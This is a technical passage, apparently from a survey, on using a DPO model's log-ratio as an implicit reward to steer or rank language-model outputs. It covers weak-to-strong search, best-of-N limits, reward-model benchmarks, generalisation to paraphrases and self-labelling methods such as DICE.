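Suppose W and K are both 2 and a chunk is three words. The target model's first four chunks for the egg question might be "Until it is" (−0.9), "Eight minutes, then" (0.7), "That depends on" (0.4) and "Boil it until" (−0.2). The search keeps the second and third. In the next round it might find "Eight minutes, then cool it down" (0.9), "Eight minutes, then wait and see" (0.2), "That depends on your taste, really" (−0.3) and "That depends on size, usually eight" (1.3). The last one now scores highest, but a search with W = 1 would have discarded its opening, which ranked second in the first round.

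At extreme settings, the algorithm reduces to more familiar ones. With W = 1, K = N and chunks of unlimited length, it becomes best-of-N with the log-ratio as the scorer. If L is one token and K covers the whole vocabulary, it becomes token-level beam search on the log-ratio. The target model then has no influence, because every token is a candidate regardless of its probability under the target. The search would have the same problem as contrastive decoding, where a token like "NetMessage" had the highest ratio. Sampling a few chunks from the target model mostly avoids this, because text that is very improbable under the target is almost never sampled. Short chunks still let the search drop a bad beginning early, which best-of-N cannot do.

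Weak-to-strong search uses the two small models only to score text that the target has written, without using or changing the target's probabilities. The program can therefore convert the target's tokens to plain text and split that text again with the small models' vocabulary. Unlike emulated fine-tuning, the method needs no shared vocabulary. It also works through a commercial interface that returns only text, as long as the interface can continue a partial answer.

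### Steering with GPT-2

The first experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on two tasks, writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. For each task, a scoring model labelled the preference pairs in place of humans. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on these pairs, then trained it further with DPO. They used the models from before and after DPO to steer two larger GPT-2 models (774 million and 1.5 billion parameters), Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They set W and K to 4 and L to 5, and compared the search with best-of-16 and with emulated fine-tuning at the best of five strengths.

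On summaries, the search clearly beat the other decoding methods and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. Most of the large models already wrote better summaries than the tuned GPT-2, but its guidance still improved their summaries. On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning at its best strength did better than the search wherever the models shared a vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues suggest that writing a positive review mostly requires changing single words, such as replacing "hate" with "love", whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

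Varying the settings supports this explanation. With a fixed budget of 16 chunks per round, reviews came out best when the search kept one partial answer and tried 16 continuations. Summaries came out best with eight partial answers and two continuations each, probably because a summary that starts well can turn out badly. Shorter chunks also improved reviews, while medium-length chunks worked best for summaries.

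In both tasks, the same scoring model labelled the training pairs and graded the results. The experiments therefore show that the search finds text with a high learned reward, and that this reward carries over to much larger models. They provide less evidence about whether human readers would prefer the text.

### Steering chat models in 2024

AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 everyday instructions and corrects for answer length, was a harder test. Zhou and colleagues used two pairs of tuned and untuned 7B models that other developers had published. On their own, the tuned Zephyr model won 13.2% of comparisons and the untuned one 7.5%. For the Tulu pair, the figures were 9.5% and 9.0%. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent.

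| Target model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

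Both pairs improved every target, including targets that were far better than the models guiding them. The two Tulu models scored almost the same on this measure, yet guiding with the difference between them raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score by 4.7 points. How well a pair answers questions is evidently a poor predictor of how useful its log-ratio will be.

Token-level steering was possible only for the two Llama-2 targets, which use the same vocabulary as the model pairs. It changed their win rates by at most about one point, and lowered them more often than it raised them. Two independent reward models also scored the answers. Both ranked the search first in every case except Llama-2-70B chat with the Tulu pair, where they ranked emulated fine-tuning above it.

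Much of the gain came from scoring with the log-ratio rather than from searching in chunks. With the Zephyr pair and the same number of samples, best-of-N provided 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained by Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 3.6 of the 4.1 gained by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The remaining half point for the OpenAI model could easily be chance with 805 prompts. Search had little room to help that model because it used chunks of 100 tokens. Shorter chunks would have cost more, since the API doesn't store its work between calls and charges for processing the whole text again with each new chunk.

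The 7B and 8B targets generated 16 chunks for every one used in the answer, and the 70B and OpenAI targets generated four. The small pair also processed every candidate. A target can generate the chunks in parallel, so the user doesn't wait 16 times as long, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

### What later searches changed

Several later methods still choose between chunks but score them differently. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) describes two ways to rank chunks: the log-ratio and a trained value network. According to *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, the method steers individual tokens with the log-ratio and ranks chunks with the value network. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* both run chunk-level beam search as a baseline, scoring chunks with an explicit reward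 model. The argument that a partial answer's score estimates how good the complete answer will be no longer applies, because a reward model trained only on complete answers isn't guaranteed to score partial ones that way.

*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) keeps the small pair's log-ratio and replaces the beam with Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is a partial answer. The search repeatedly starts at the prompt and moves down the tree, choosing branches by their score, how seldom it has visited them and how uncertain the target model is there. At the end of the branch, the target model samples K new chunks. Unlike beam search, which cannot return to an answer it has dropped, tree search can go back to a neglected branch when the favoured one scores poorly.

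*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) extends contrastive scoring to mathematics and science questions, using about 1.5 times as much compute as beam search by likelihood.

Alignment-aware decoding needs no third model. It applies a DPO model's own log-ratio to that model's output, greedily picking the token with the highest ratio at each position. To keep the output close to ordinary text, it considers only tokens that pass the filter from contrastive decoding, applied to the DPO model's probabilities. On OLMo-2, a family of open models, GPT-4-turbo preferred the result to the DPO model's own greedy output in 71.5% of comparisons at 7B and 75.2% at 13B. In a human study with a 3B Llama model, 40 raters preferred it to the same baseline 58.7% of the time, but this figure is rough because the study had only 502 judgements spread over four baselines.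 On a single GPU, the method runs at roughly half the speed of ordinary decoding.

On one dataset, the reward score of *Alignment-Aware Decoding* fell from 19.3 to 13.1 or lower when the reference was a smaller general-purpose chat model instead of the model DPO started from. The method also gave mixed results on models trained with PPO. Its gains were smaller when DPO had adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set, probably because the tuned model had already learned more of the preferences, leaving less for decoding to add.

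### Pushing an imperfect score too far

When alignment-aware decoding searched on the same score with several beams instead of one, reward scores dropped rapidly as beams were added. Part of the problem was predictable tokens, where both models are nearly certain and the ratio carries no information but can still override the obvious continuation. Ignoring the ratio wherever the model was confident made extra beams useful.

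Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain why more candidates can lower quality. They treat a score as true quality plus random noise of size σ. Among n candidates, one is good and the others are worse by a gap Δ. The good candidate gets one draw of noise, but the best-looking bad candidate has the luckiest of n − 1 draws, and its expected bonus grows roughly as σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting the bonus equal to the gap gives the largest pool that should still help:

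n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates if the gap equals the noise, about 8 if the gap is twice the noise, and about 91 if it is three times the noise. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search. The estimate is cautious because it assumes there is only one good candidate, while beam search keeps several.

The test used 5,975 reasoning questions and three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the search scored candidates by perplexity, a length-adjusted form of the model's own likelihood, widening the beam from one to four left one model's result unchanged and lowered the others by 5.4 and 3.9 points. With a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps, the same search raised results by between 3.4 and 8.9 points. Likelihood search therefore improved none of the three models here, although it had helped with Reddit summaries.

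Dalal and colleagues did not test a log-ratio, but they cite a 2025 finding by Luo and colleagues that the Q-functions a model learns implicitly during fine-tuning are over-optimistic and degrade beam search. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood should remove some of the noise in likelihood, such as inflated scores for stock phrases, but it adds the reference model's own errors. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, whereas a log-ratio that overrates long answers would overrate every long candidate, and a larger pool would contain more of them.

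For best-of-N, the theory is kinder. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a scorer's error ε by how often it ranks two of the target's answers differently from the true reward. They prove that best-of-N loses to an ideal policy by at most about

N × ε × log(1/ε) + (a term for good answers that the target rarely writes)

A larger N shrinks the last term and increases the first. With the best choice of N, no other way of selecting from samples can guarantee a much better win rate. This result suits the log-ratio because it depends only on the order of answers to one prompt, so the unknown β and the constant for each prompt make no difference. The small pair does need to rank the target's text well, and that text may be quite unlike the text the pair was trained on.

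The bound is loose in practice. If a scorer gets one pair in five wrong, the first term passes 1, the largest possible loss, at N = 4 even before any constant factors. The bound is therefore more useful for describing the trade-off than for choosing N. Sriraman and Block also propose returning a random answer from the top 1/M of the samples instead of the best one. Drawing more samples then locates the cut-off more precisely without selecting more extreme scores, and performance no longer decays as N grows.

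These guarantees cover a single choice among complete answers. Best-of-4 can make an answer at most four times as likely as it was under the target. A chunk-level search with W = 1 and K = 4 chooses the best of four at every chunk, so over ten chunks the limit rises to 4¹⁰, about a million. This is why short chunks steer so strongly and why they give the search more opportunity to exploit errors in the score.

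The right amount of caution may differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) find that taking the top-scoring answer is reasonable when very high scores are rare, and risky when many candidates score near the maximum. Their method estimates the upper tail of the score distribution for each prompt and adjusts the selection accordingly. The analysis assumes scores between 0 and 1, so a developer would have to rescale a log-ratio, which has no fixed maximum.

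Small scoring errors also add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with random strings of two letters, *a* and *b*. If the scorer overrates every string ending in *a* by 10%, token-by-token steering picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 1,000 letters, that makes about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, a shift larger than the normal random spread of about 16.

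They also prove that errors do not build up in this way if the scores are the exact values for some reward, even the wrong one. A log-ratio meets this condition when its own reference model is the one being steered, because every tuned model is optimal for its own log-ratio. When a small pair steers a different model, the scores are no longer exact values for that model's continuations, so the proof does not apply.

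A search can also go wrong when its values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues show that methods designed to maximise reward can earn less of it than methods designed to sample from the ideal distribution. Suppose that β = 1 and there are two possible openings. The first leads to a reward of 10 in 1% of the reference model's continuations and to 0 in the rest, while the second always leads to 5. The first has a value of log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99) = 5.4 and the second has a value of 5, so a search with W = 1 keeps only the first. If the target then samples four continuations with the same probabilities as the reference model, it has a 4% chance of finding the reward of 10, and the search earns 0.4 on average instead of 5. Keeping both openings would have avoided the loss. Rohatgi and colleagues' own algorithm, VGB, occasionally erases text and tries again, with probabilities chosen so that errors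 in the scores of partial answers don't distort the final distribution.

Another option is to soften the score itself. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add up the log-probabilities of several models with weights that may be negative. Likelihood search and log-ratio search both fit this form. Giving the reference model a weight of −w yields, up to a constant for each prompt,

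β (log π* − w log π_ref) = r + (1 − w) β log π_ref

With w = 0 this is likelihood search, and with w = 1 it is the pure log-ratio. Values in between still partly favour ordinary text. Wang and colleagues fit their weights on a small set of questions by generating several answers to each and shifting the weights towards the combinations that pick the right ones. In visual question answering and school mathematics, this made the selection more robust to a bad scorer. The calibration needs trustworthy grades for the sample answers. These are easy to get in mathematics, but for open-ended requests they would have to come from people or another reward model.

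## 2024 to 2026: How well the ratio ranks answers

Best-of-N and chunk-level search use a score only to rank candidates. A direct test of the log-ratio is therefore to take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair already identified, and count how often that answer has the higher log-ratio. The same test works for explicit reward models, and random guessing gets half the pairs right.

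### Benchmarks for reward models

For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,985 such pairs on chat, trick questions, safety, mathematics and code, and tested more than 80 models on them. The best explicit reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0. A 70B Tulu 2 DPO model scored 76.1, and its 7B version scored 71.7. The tenfold increase in size added only about four points, which is encouraging for steering generation with a small pair of models.

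DPO models did much worse on another set of pairs, drawn from older preference datasets such as human comparisons of summaries. The 70B Tulu model got 52.8% of these right, hardly better than guessing, while good explicit reward models got about 75%. Some explicit models had trained on the same datasets, but the Starling models had not, and the larger one still got 71.4%.

The leaderboard can't show whether the form of the reward caused these differences, because the models also differed in size, training data and starting point. There is clearer evidence that the reference model matters. When Lambert and colleagues rescored 14 DPO models using only the tuned model's probabilities, average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18 points. With a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy dropped to about chance. This is a practical problem because some developers publish a DPO model without saying which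 model they started from.

In many RewardBench pairs a stronger model wrote the better answer, so a scorer can do well by recognising that model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes this harder by using GPT-4o to write both answers in most pairs, with a subtle error in one. One wrong answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Each answer also comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting.

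The comparison used explicit reward models and DPO models from the Tulu family, trained on the same four preference datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Explicit reward model | DPO log-ratio | DPO model without its reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
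| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The log-ratio won on every dataset by 2 to 5 points, but lost on every dataset without the reference model. This is the best result for implicit rewards in any of these comparisons. But all the scores in the table are low, and the log-ratio was still biased towards elaborate answers. An earlier 13B Tulu DPO model ranked 86.9% of pairs correctly when the right answer had the more elaborate style, and 37.7% when the wrong one did. The best explicit reward model on the benchmark had a similar gap, at 89.0% and 46.6%.

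### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A month earlier, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using a larger set of controlled comparisons. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on pairs from that dataset or from five others.

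On familiar data the two were about equally accurate. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, and averaging the published accuracies over the nine combinations of model and dataset gives 76.7% for the log-ratio and 76.6% for the explicit model. On the other datasets the averages were 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that using the log-ratio under distribution shift lowers accuracy by 3% on average and 7% at most. Accuracy fell far more than that for both kinds of model when the dataset changed, by about 13 points for the log-ratio and 10 for the explicit model.

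The datasets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so the team also varied one at a time. In one experiment, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but versions of Llama-3-8B wrote new answers and GPT-4 labelled them. The explicit model did better in both. The second experiment resembles steering, where a pair ranks answers written by a different model.

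A 2B log-ratio trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena was an exception. It beat its explicit counterpart by about one point on two other chat datasets, and by 60.1% to 56.3% on RewardBench. With either of the other two training sets, the explicit model won on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points. The disagreement with RM-Bench may therefore come partly from the choice of training and test data.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of this 3-point gap on further training. They started from a 2B Gemma model that had already been through DPO. In each round, the model wrote eight answers per prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the language model trained on these pairs with DPO. The table gives the language model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

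| Reward model | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Labels from the explicit reward model added 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 for labels from the log-ratio. The experiment used a single small language model, so the exact proportion between the two gains means little.

### Ranking answers without being able to write them

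One popular explanation for the weaker results is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them, because raising an answer's reward also raises the probability of writing it. Writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one, which is all an explicit reward model has to do.

Razin, Yong Lin (the first author of the previous study) and colleagues, mainly at Princeton, tested this idea and rejected it in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They first showed that it rests on confusing a ratio with a probability. If we multiply the reference model's probability of every right answer by the same factor, exp(δ/β), and renormalise, every right answer has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every wrong one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of a right answer has grown by at most that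 factor. If the reference model finds a right answer once in a billion attempts and the factor is 20, the tuned model finds one at most once in 50 million.

Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. The team generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks of ten points each, and paired every network with one valid and one invalid route. They trained both kinds of reward model from the 1B Pythia model.

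On the test networks, the log-ratio ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward model 98.0%. When asked to write a route for each training and test network, the implicit model's underlying language model produced no valid routes. A model can therefore rank answers accurately without being able to write a valid one, at least for a task with a precise definition of a right answer.

### How one update spreads to other answers

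Razin and colleagues looked for the cause by analyzing how a single training step changes the scores of answers outside the training data. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a list of numbers h. The linear layer of an explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of these numbers, using one list of weights. To predict the next token, a language model uses a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and these lists form the unembedding matrix. The analysis assumes that h stays fixed and that training changes only these final weights.

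After one step on a preference pair, an explicit reward model's score for some other answer changes by

η · g · ⟨h(other), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

Here η is the step size, and g is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the current ranking of the pair is worse. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two representations point in the same direction. An answer therefore gains if its representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected answer's. Its wording matters only through the representation, which encodes meaning, so a paraphrase of that answer should gain too.

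For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the other answer and a token in the training answers. Each term is the inner product of the representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p(other answer's token in the training answer's context) − p(training answer's token in the other answer's context) + (overlap of the two next-token distributions)

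Terms for the chosen answer count positively and those for the rejected answer negatively. When the tokens are the same, ρ is positive and the update spreads as intended. When they differ, ρ can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. Synonyms are often likely in each other's place, so raising the probability of one takes probability from the other.

Suppose the prompt is "Should an egg go into boiling water?" and a model can answer with one of four words. In the training pair, "Yes" is the preferred answer and "No" is the rejected one. Suppose also that the explicit model's representation is a single number for agreement.

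| Answer | In training | Probability before | Log-ratio after one step | Representation | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | chosen | 0.4 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "No" | rejected | 0.3 | −0.63 | −1.0 | −0.50 |
| "Certainly" | no | 0.2 | −0.13 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| "Nope" | no | 0.1 | −0.13 | −0.9 | −0.45 |

The step raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers that of "No" by 0.5. Renormalising then lowers every word's log-probability by 0.13. "Certainly" and "Nope" therefore end with equal log-ratios, and further training on "Yes" and "No" will keep them equal. The explicit model, by contrast, has learned to rank all four words.

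A theorem in the paper generalizes this. It assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, that every training answer is one token long, that both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that training uses gradient descent with a small enough step. The reference is the language model at the start of training. Under these conditions, an implicit reward model always gives the same reward to two one-token answers that never appeared in training, so its accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, however good the representations are.

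Under the same assumptions, an explicit reward model will eventually rank at least as many of these pairs correctly as the max-margin separator, which is the list of weights that separates chosen from rejected training answers by the widest margin. The explicit model therefore generalises to new words if the representations put agreement on one side and disagreement on the other.

Few real answers consist entirely of tokens missing from the training data, and in real training the representations change too. The theorem identifies a mechanism in an extreme case, so experiments are needed to measure how much that mechanism matters in practice.

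### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In the first such experiment, which stayed close to the theory, Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones, such as "My judgement: no". They then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this time updating all the weights. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the team replaced those answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

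That is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something about the paraphrases but tended to rank them in reverse. The formula for ρ suggests that when training raises the probability of "yes" after an opening that leads to agreement, it lowers the probability of rivals such as "absolutely" in similar contexts, and when it lowers the probability of "no" after an opening that leads to disagreement, it raises the probability of rivals such as "nope". The experiment's setup strongly favored this effect, because the training data had only eight different answers and training made 50 passes over it.

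A more realistic experiment used six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The team trained reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of everyday requests with preference labels from GPT-4. For testing, they also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the held-out answers and translate them into French and Spanish. The table shows the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

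| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same answers, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| The same answers in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| The same answers in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics from RewardBench | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics from RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code from RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models did better whenever the subject stayed the same, but the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The same pattern appeared after training on 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. On different mathematics problems, the explicit models ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly and the implicit models 51.5%. On code, the explicit models ranked 60.4% correctly and the implicit models 74.0%.

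Razin and colleagues have no explanation for the implicit models' success on new subjects. In the code pairs, the right and wrong programs often differ by only one or two tokens, so a score that reacts strongly to individual tokens may have an advantage. On the RewardBench mathematics problems, implicit models trained on chat ranked 73.7% of pairs correctly, against 51.5% for those trained on mathematics. This result is harder to interpret because RewardBench pairs reference solutions with a language model's wrong solutions, and a preference for one style of writing could by itself produce a high or low score.

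The gap of more than 10 points on held-out chat answers also conflicts with the earlier finding that the two kinds of model are equal on familiar data. The amount of training data may explain this. Lin's team trained on about 100,000 samples from UltraFeedback, and with more pairs, fewer test answers contain wording that the model has never ranked.

The Princeton team ruled out two other causes. An explicit reward model kept its advantage when it averaged the representations at every token instead of using only the last one, and an implicit model was still weaker without a reference model. The team also trained language models to say whether an answer was correct, using the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward, and these generalised much like the explicit models. So a reward can come from a token probability and still carry over to new wording, as long as it isn't the probability of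 the answer's own tokens.

### Labelling a model's own answers

Despite these weaknesses, the log-ratio is an easy source of preference labels for anyone who already has the tuned and untuned models. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DICE, a method in which a DPO model labels its own answers. In each round, the model samples several answers to a prompt and trains with DPO on the two that have the highest and lowest log-ratios. The model from the start of the round becomes the new reference.

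The unmodified log-ratio had a strong preference for long answers. In the first round, the answers it labelled as better were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it labelled as worse. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for length:

score = β × log-ratio − α × length

α is chosen so that better and worse answers have about the same average length. A value of 0.023 brought the average difference to −21 characters. Some of the original preference data is also mixed in, because errors in the log-ratio could otherwise erase what the model learned from that data.

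DICE raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 points for a 7B Zephyr model and by 9.4 points for an 8B Llama-3 model, without any new labels from people or other models. Chen and colleagues report that it was competitive with explicit reward models trained on the same initial data. Both gains are much larger than the one-point gain in Lin's experiment, which used a smaller model and neither of the two corrections.

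It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on its own opinion. Let π₀ be the original reference and π₁ the first DPO model. If the labels followed the implicit reward exactly and the next round of training reached its optimum, the result would be

π₂ ∝ π₁ × (π₁ / π₀) = π₀ × (π₁ / π₀)²

This is the model that decoding-time realignment produces at a strength of 2. In the ideal case, a round of DICE adds no information about what people want and only pushes the model further in the direction of the first round. That helps if the first round stopped too early or used too large a β. The length penalty and the old preference data do add something, and DPO may learn better from a model's own answers than from a fixed set written by others.

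### Pairs that did not come from DPO

The derivation requires the denominator of the ratio to be the model from which preference tuning started. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) dropped this requirement in *Dr. SoW*, short for "density ratio of strong over weak". Their score is the log-probability of an answer under a better-aligned model minus its log-probability under a less-aligned one. They tried 221 pairs of models, 100 from the Llama 8B family and 121 from the Mistral 7B family, and measured each model's alignment by its win rate on Arena-Hard.

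Pairs with a wider gap in alignment between the two models scored higher on RewardBench. With no gap, accuracy was about 50%. How the stronger model was tuned mattered less, and ratios from models trained with several alternatives to DPO worked well. The 221 results aren't independent, because the same models appear in many pairs, but the pattern held in both families.

One comparison seems to contradict the theory directly. Xu and colleagues took models from several successive rounds of DPO, where each round uses the previous model as its reference. Replacing that reference with the original pretrained model gave a better score. But the ratio between the last and the previous model contains only what the last round changed, while the ratio to the pretrained model is the sum of the changes from every round:

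log(π₃ / π₀) = log(π₃ / π₂) + log(π₂ / π₁) + log(π₁ / π₀)

If each round taught the model something about preferences, the sum over all rounds should rank answers better than the last round's term alone. With a single round of DPO, the correct reference can still be best. For one Mistral model, the ratio to its supervised fine-tuned predecessor scored 77.2 on RewardBench, and the ratio to the pretrained model scored 71.9. The original RewardBench study got near-random results with a wrong reference built on a different base model, whereas Xu and colleagues recommend taking both models from the same family.

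Adding instructions before the user's prompt can also change the score. When both models in this Mistral pair received instructions about safe answers, accuracy on safety questions rose from 82.4% to 91.0%. Instructions and examples for code and mathematics raised accuracy on reasoning from 73.8% to 89.7%. A version that chose the instructions according to the prompt scored 82.6 overall. When the researchers asked the DPO model directly which answer was better, it did no better than chance, so comparing the two models provided information that the DPO model's direct answers did not.

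The team then used the pair to label answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained that model on the labels. The reward models picked from 32 sampled answers per prompt, and the table gives the resulting win rates in per cent.

| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| Fine-tuned and pretrained model | 23.3 | 23.5 |
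| DPO and fine-tuned model | 39.9 | 34.6 |
| The same pair with chosen instructions | 40.7 | 37.4 |
| ArmoRM, an explicit reward model | 55.2 | 30.6 |

The explicit reward model did much better than the log-ratio on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, but worse on Arena-Hard. Models trained on the log-ratio's labels wrote longer answers, which may explain much of their lead on Arena-Hard. A variant that used the safety instructions for every prompt produced the longest answers and the highest Arena-Hard score, 39.4%, but scored only 30.0% on AlpacaEval 2.

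### Using the size of the gap to select data

When a dataset already has labels, the log-ratio can help decide which pairs are worth training on. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use an existing DPO model and its reference to compute the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. They then train another model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest difference.

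DICE instead builds pairs with the largest gap it can find, because the log-ratio is its only source of labels and is least likely to be wrong on those pairs. Qi and colleagues already have labels, so they look for pairs a model can still learn from. The DPO loss weights each pair by how wrong the model's current ranking is, so the model learns very little from a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

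On four preference datasets, the method beat five other ways of selecting data, both for training explicit reward models and for DPO. It also beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. Keeping between 10% and 15% of the data worked best.

The theoretical argument has two weak points. First, the smallest gaps are negative, which means the log-ratio is higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one. Such a pair could be a difficult case or a labelling mistake, and the method selects both. Second, the weight in the DPO loss depends on the gap under the model in training, but the method measures the gap with a different pair of models. The good results suggest that difficult cases outnumber mistakes in these datasets and that many of the same pairs are difficult for models of different sizes. The log-ratio only has to sort existing pairs by difficulty here, so the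 method can tolerate errors that would matter in a judge.

### From test pairs to the target model's own samples

In steering, the candidates are all samples from the target model, which makes them more alike than most benchmark pairs. They share a style and often a level of quality, so a scorer can't succeed by recognising which model writes better answers. RM-Bench is closer to this than RewardBench because one model writes both answers, and accuracy on it is much lower. Several candidates may also give the same advice in different words. If the log-ratio depends on wording as strongly as the paraphrase experiments indicate, some of the score differences between them will be noise, and best-of-N will select for that noise along with quality.

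Accuracy on pairs is still relevant to guiding generation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores are a good guide to how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. It describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, because the result also depends on the details of training. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between a reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench and the performance of models trained with it by PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

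The labelling experiments are more direct evidence, since choosing the best and worst of several samples is nearly the same operation as best-of-N. In *Dr. SoW*, a Mistral pair ranked a Llama model's samples well enough to raise the Llama model's length-corrected win rate by 17 points, so a log-ratio can be useful on text from another family of models. ArmoRM, an explicit reward model, did the same job better, with a gain of 32 points, although it also had different training data and a newer base model.

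The preference for long answers matters most when best-of-N compares complete answers of different lengths. A developer could correct for it by fitting the penalty from DICE to a sample of the target's answers. Chunk-level search is less affected, because unfinished candidates in the same round all have the same number of tokens.

Weak-to-strong search allows a rough check on whether a pair's ranking scores predict how well it guides generation. The two models in its Tulu pair showed almost no difference in alignment on AlpacaEval, so by the rule in *Dr. SoW* the pair should have been a poor guide, but it helped about as much as the Zephyr pair. Lambert and colleagues found that 7B DPO models from these two families scored nearly the same on RewardBench, 71.8 for Zephyr and 71.7 for Tulu. With only two pairs, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests testing how well a pair ranks answers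 before using it to steer generation, preferably with labelled samples from the target model.

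## 2024 to 2025: When the ratio is not the reward behind the data

Ranking tests show how often a log-ratio ranks the worse answer higher, but not why. From 2024, several teams worked out what happens to the log-ratio when one of the conditions for recovering the labellers' reward fails. Some failures distort only the size of the implicit reward, which matters more for steering than for ranking. Others put answers in the wrong order, even with unlimited data.

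### One label per pair

Suppose ten people compare the two egg answers and eight of them choose the eight-minute one. The DPO loss on their labels is smallest when the implicit reward puts that answer log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points ahead. A larger gap would raise the loss on the two dissenting labels by more than it lowered it on the other eight. But preference datasets often have a single label per pair, so no label disagrees, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without ever reaching a minimum. The loss on one label is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

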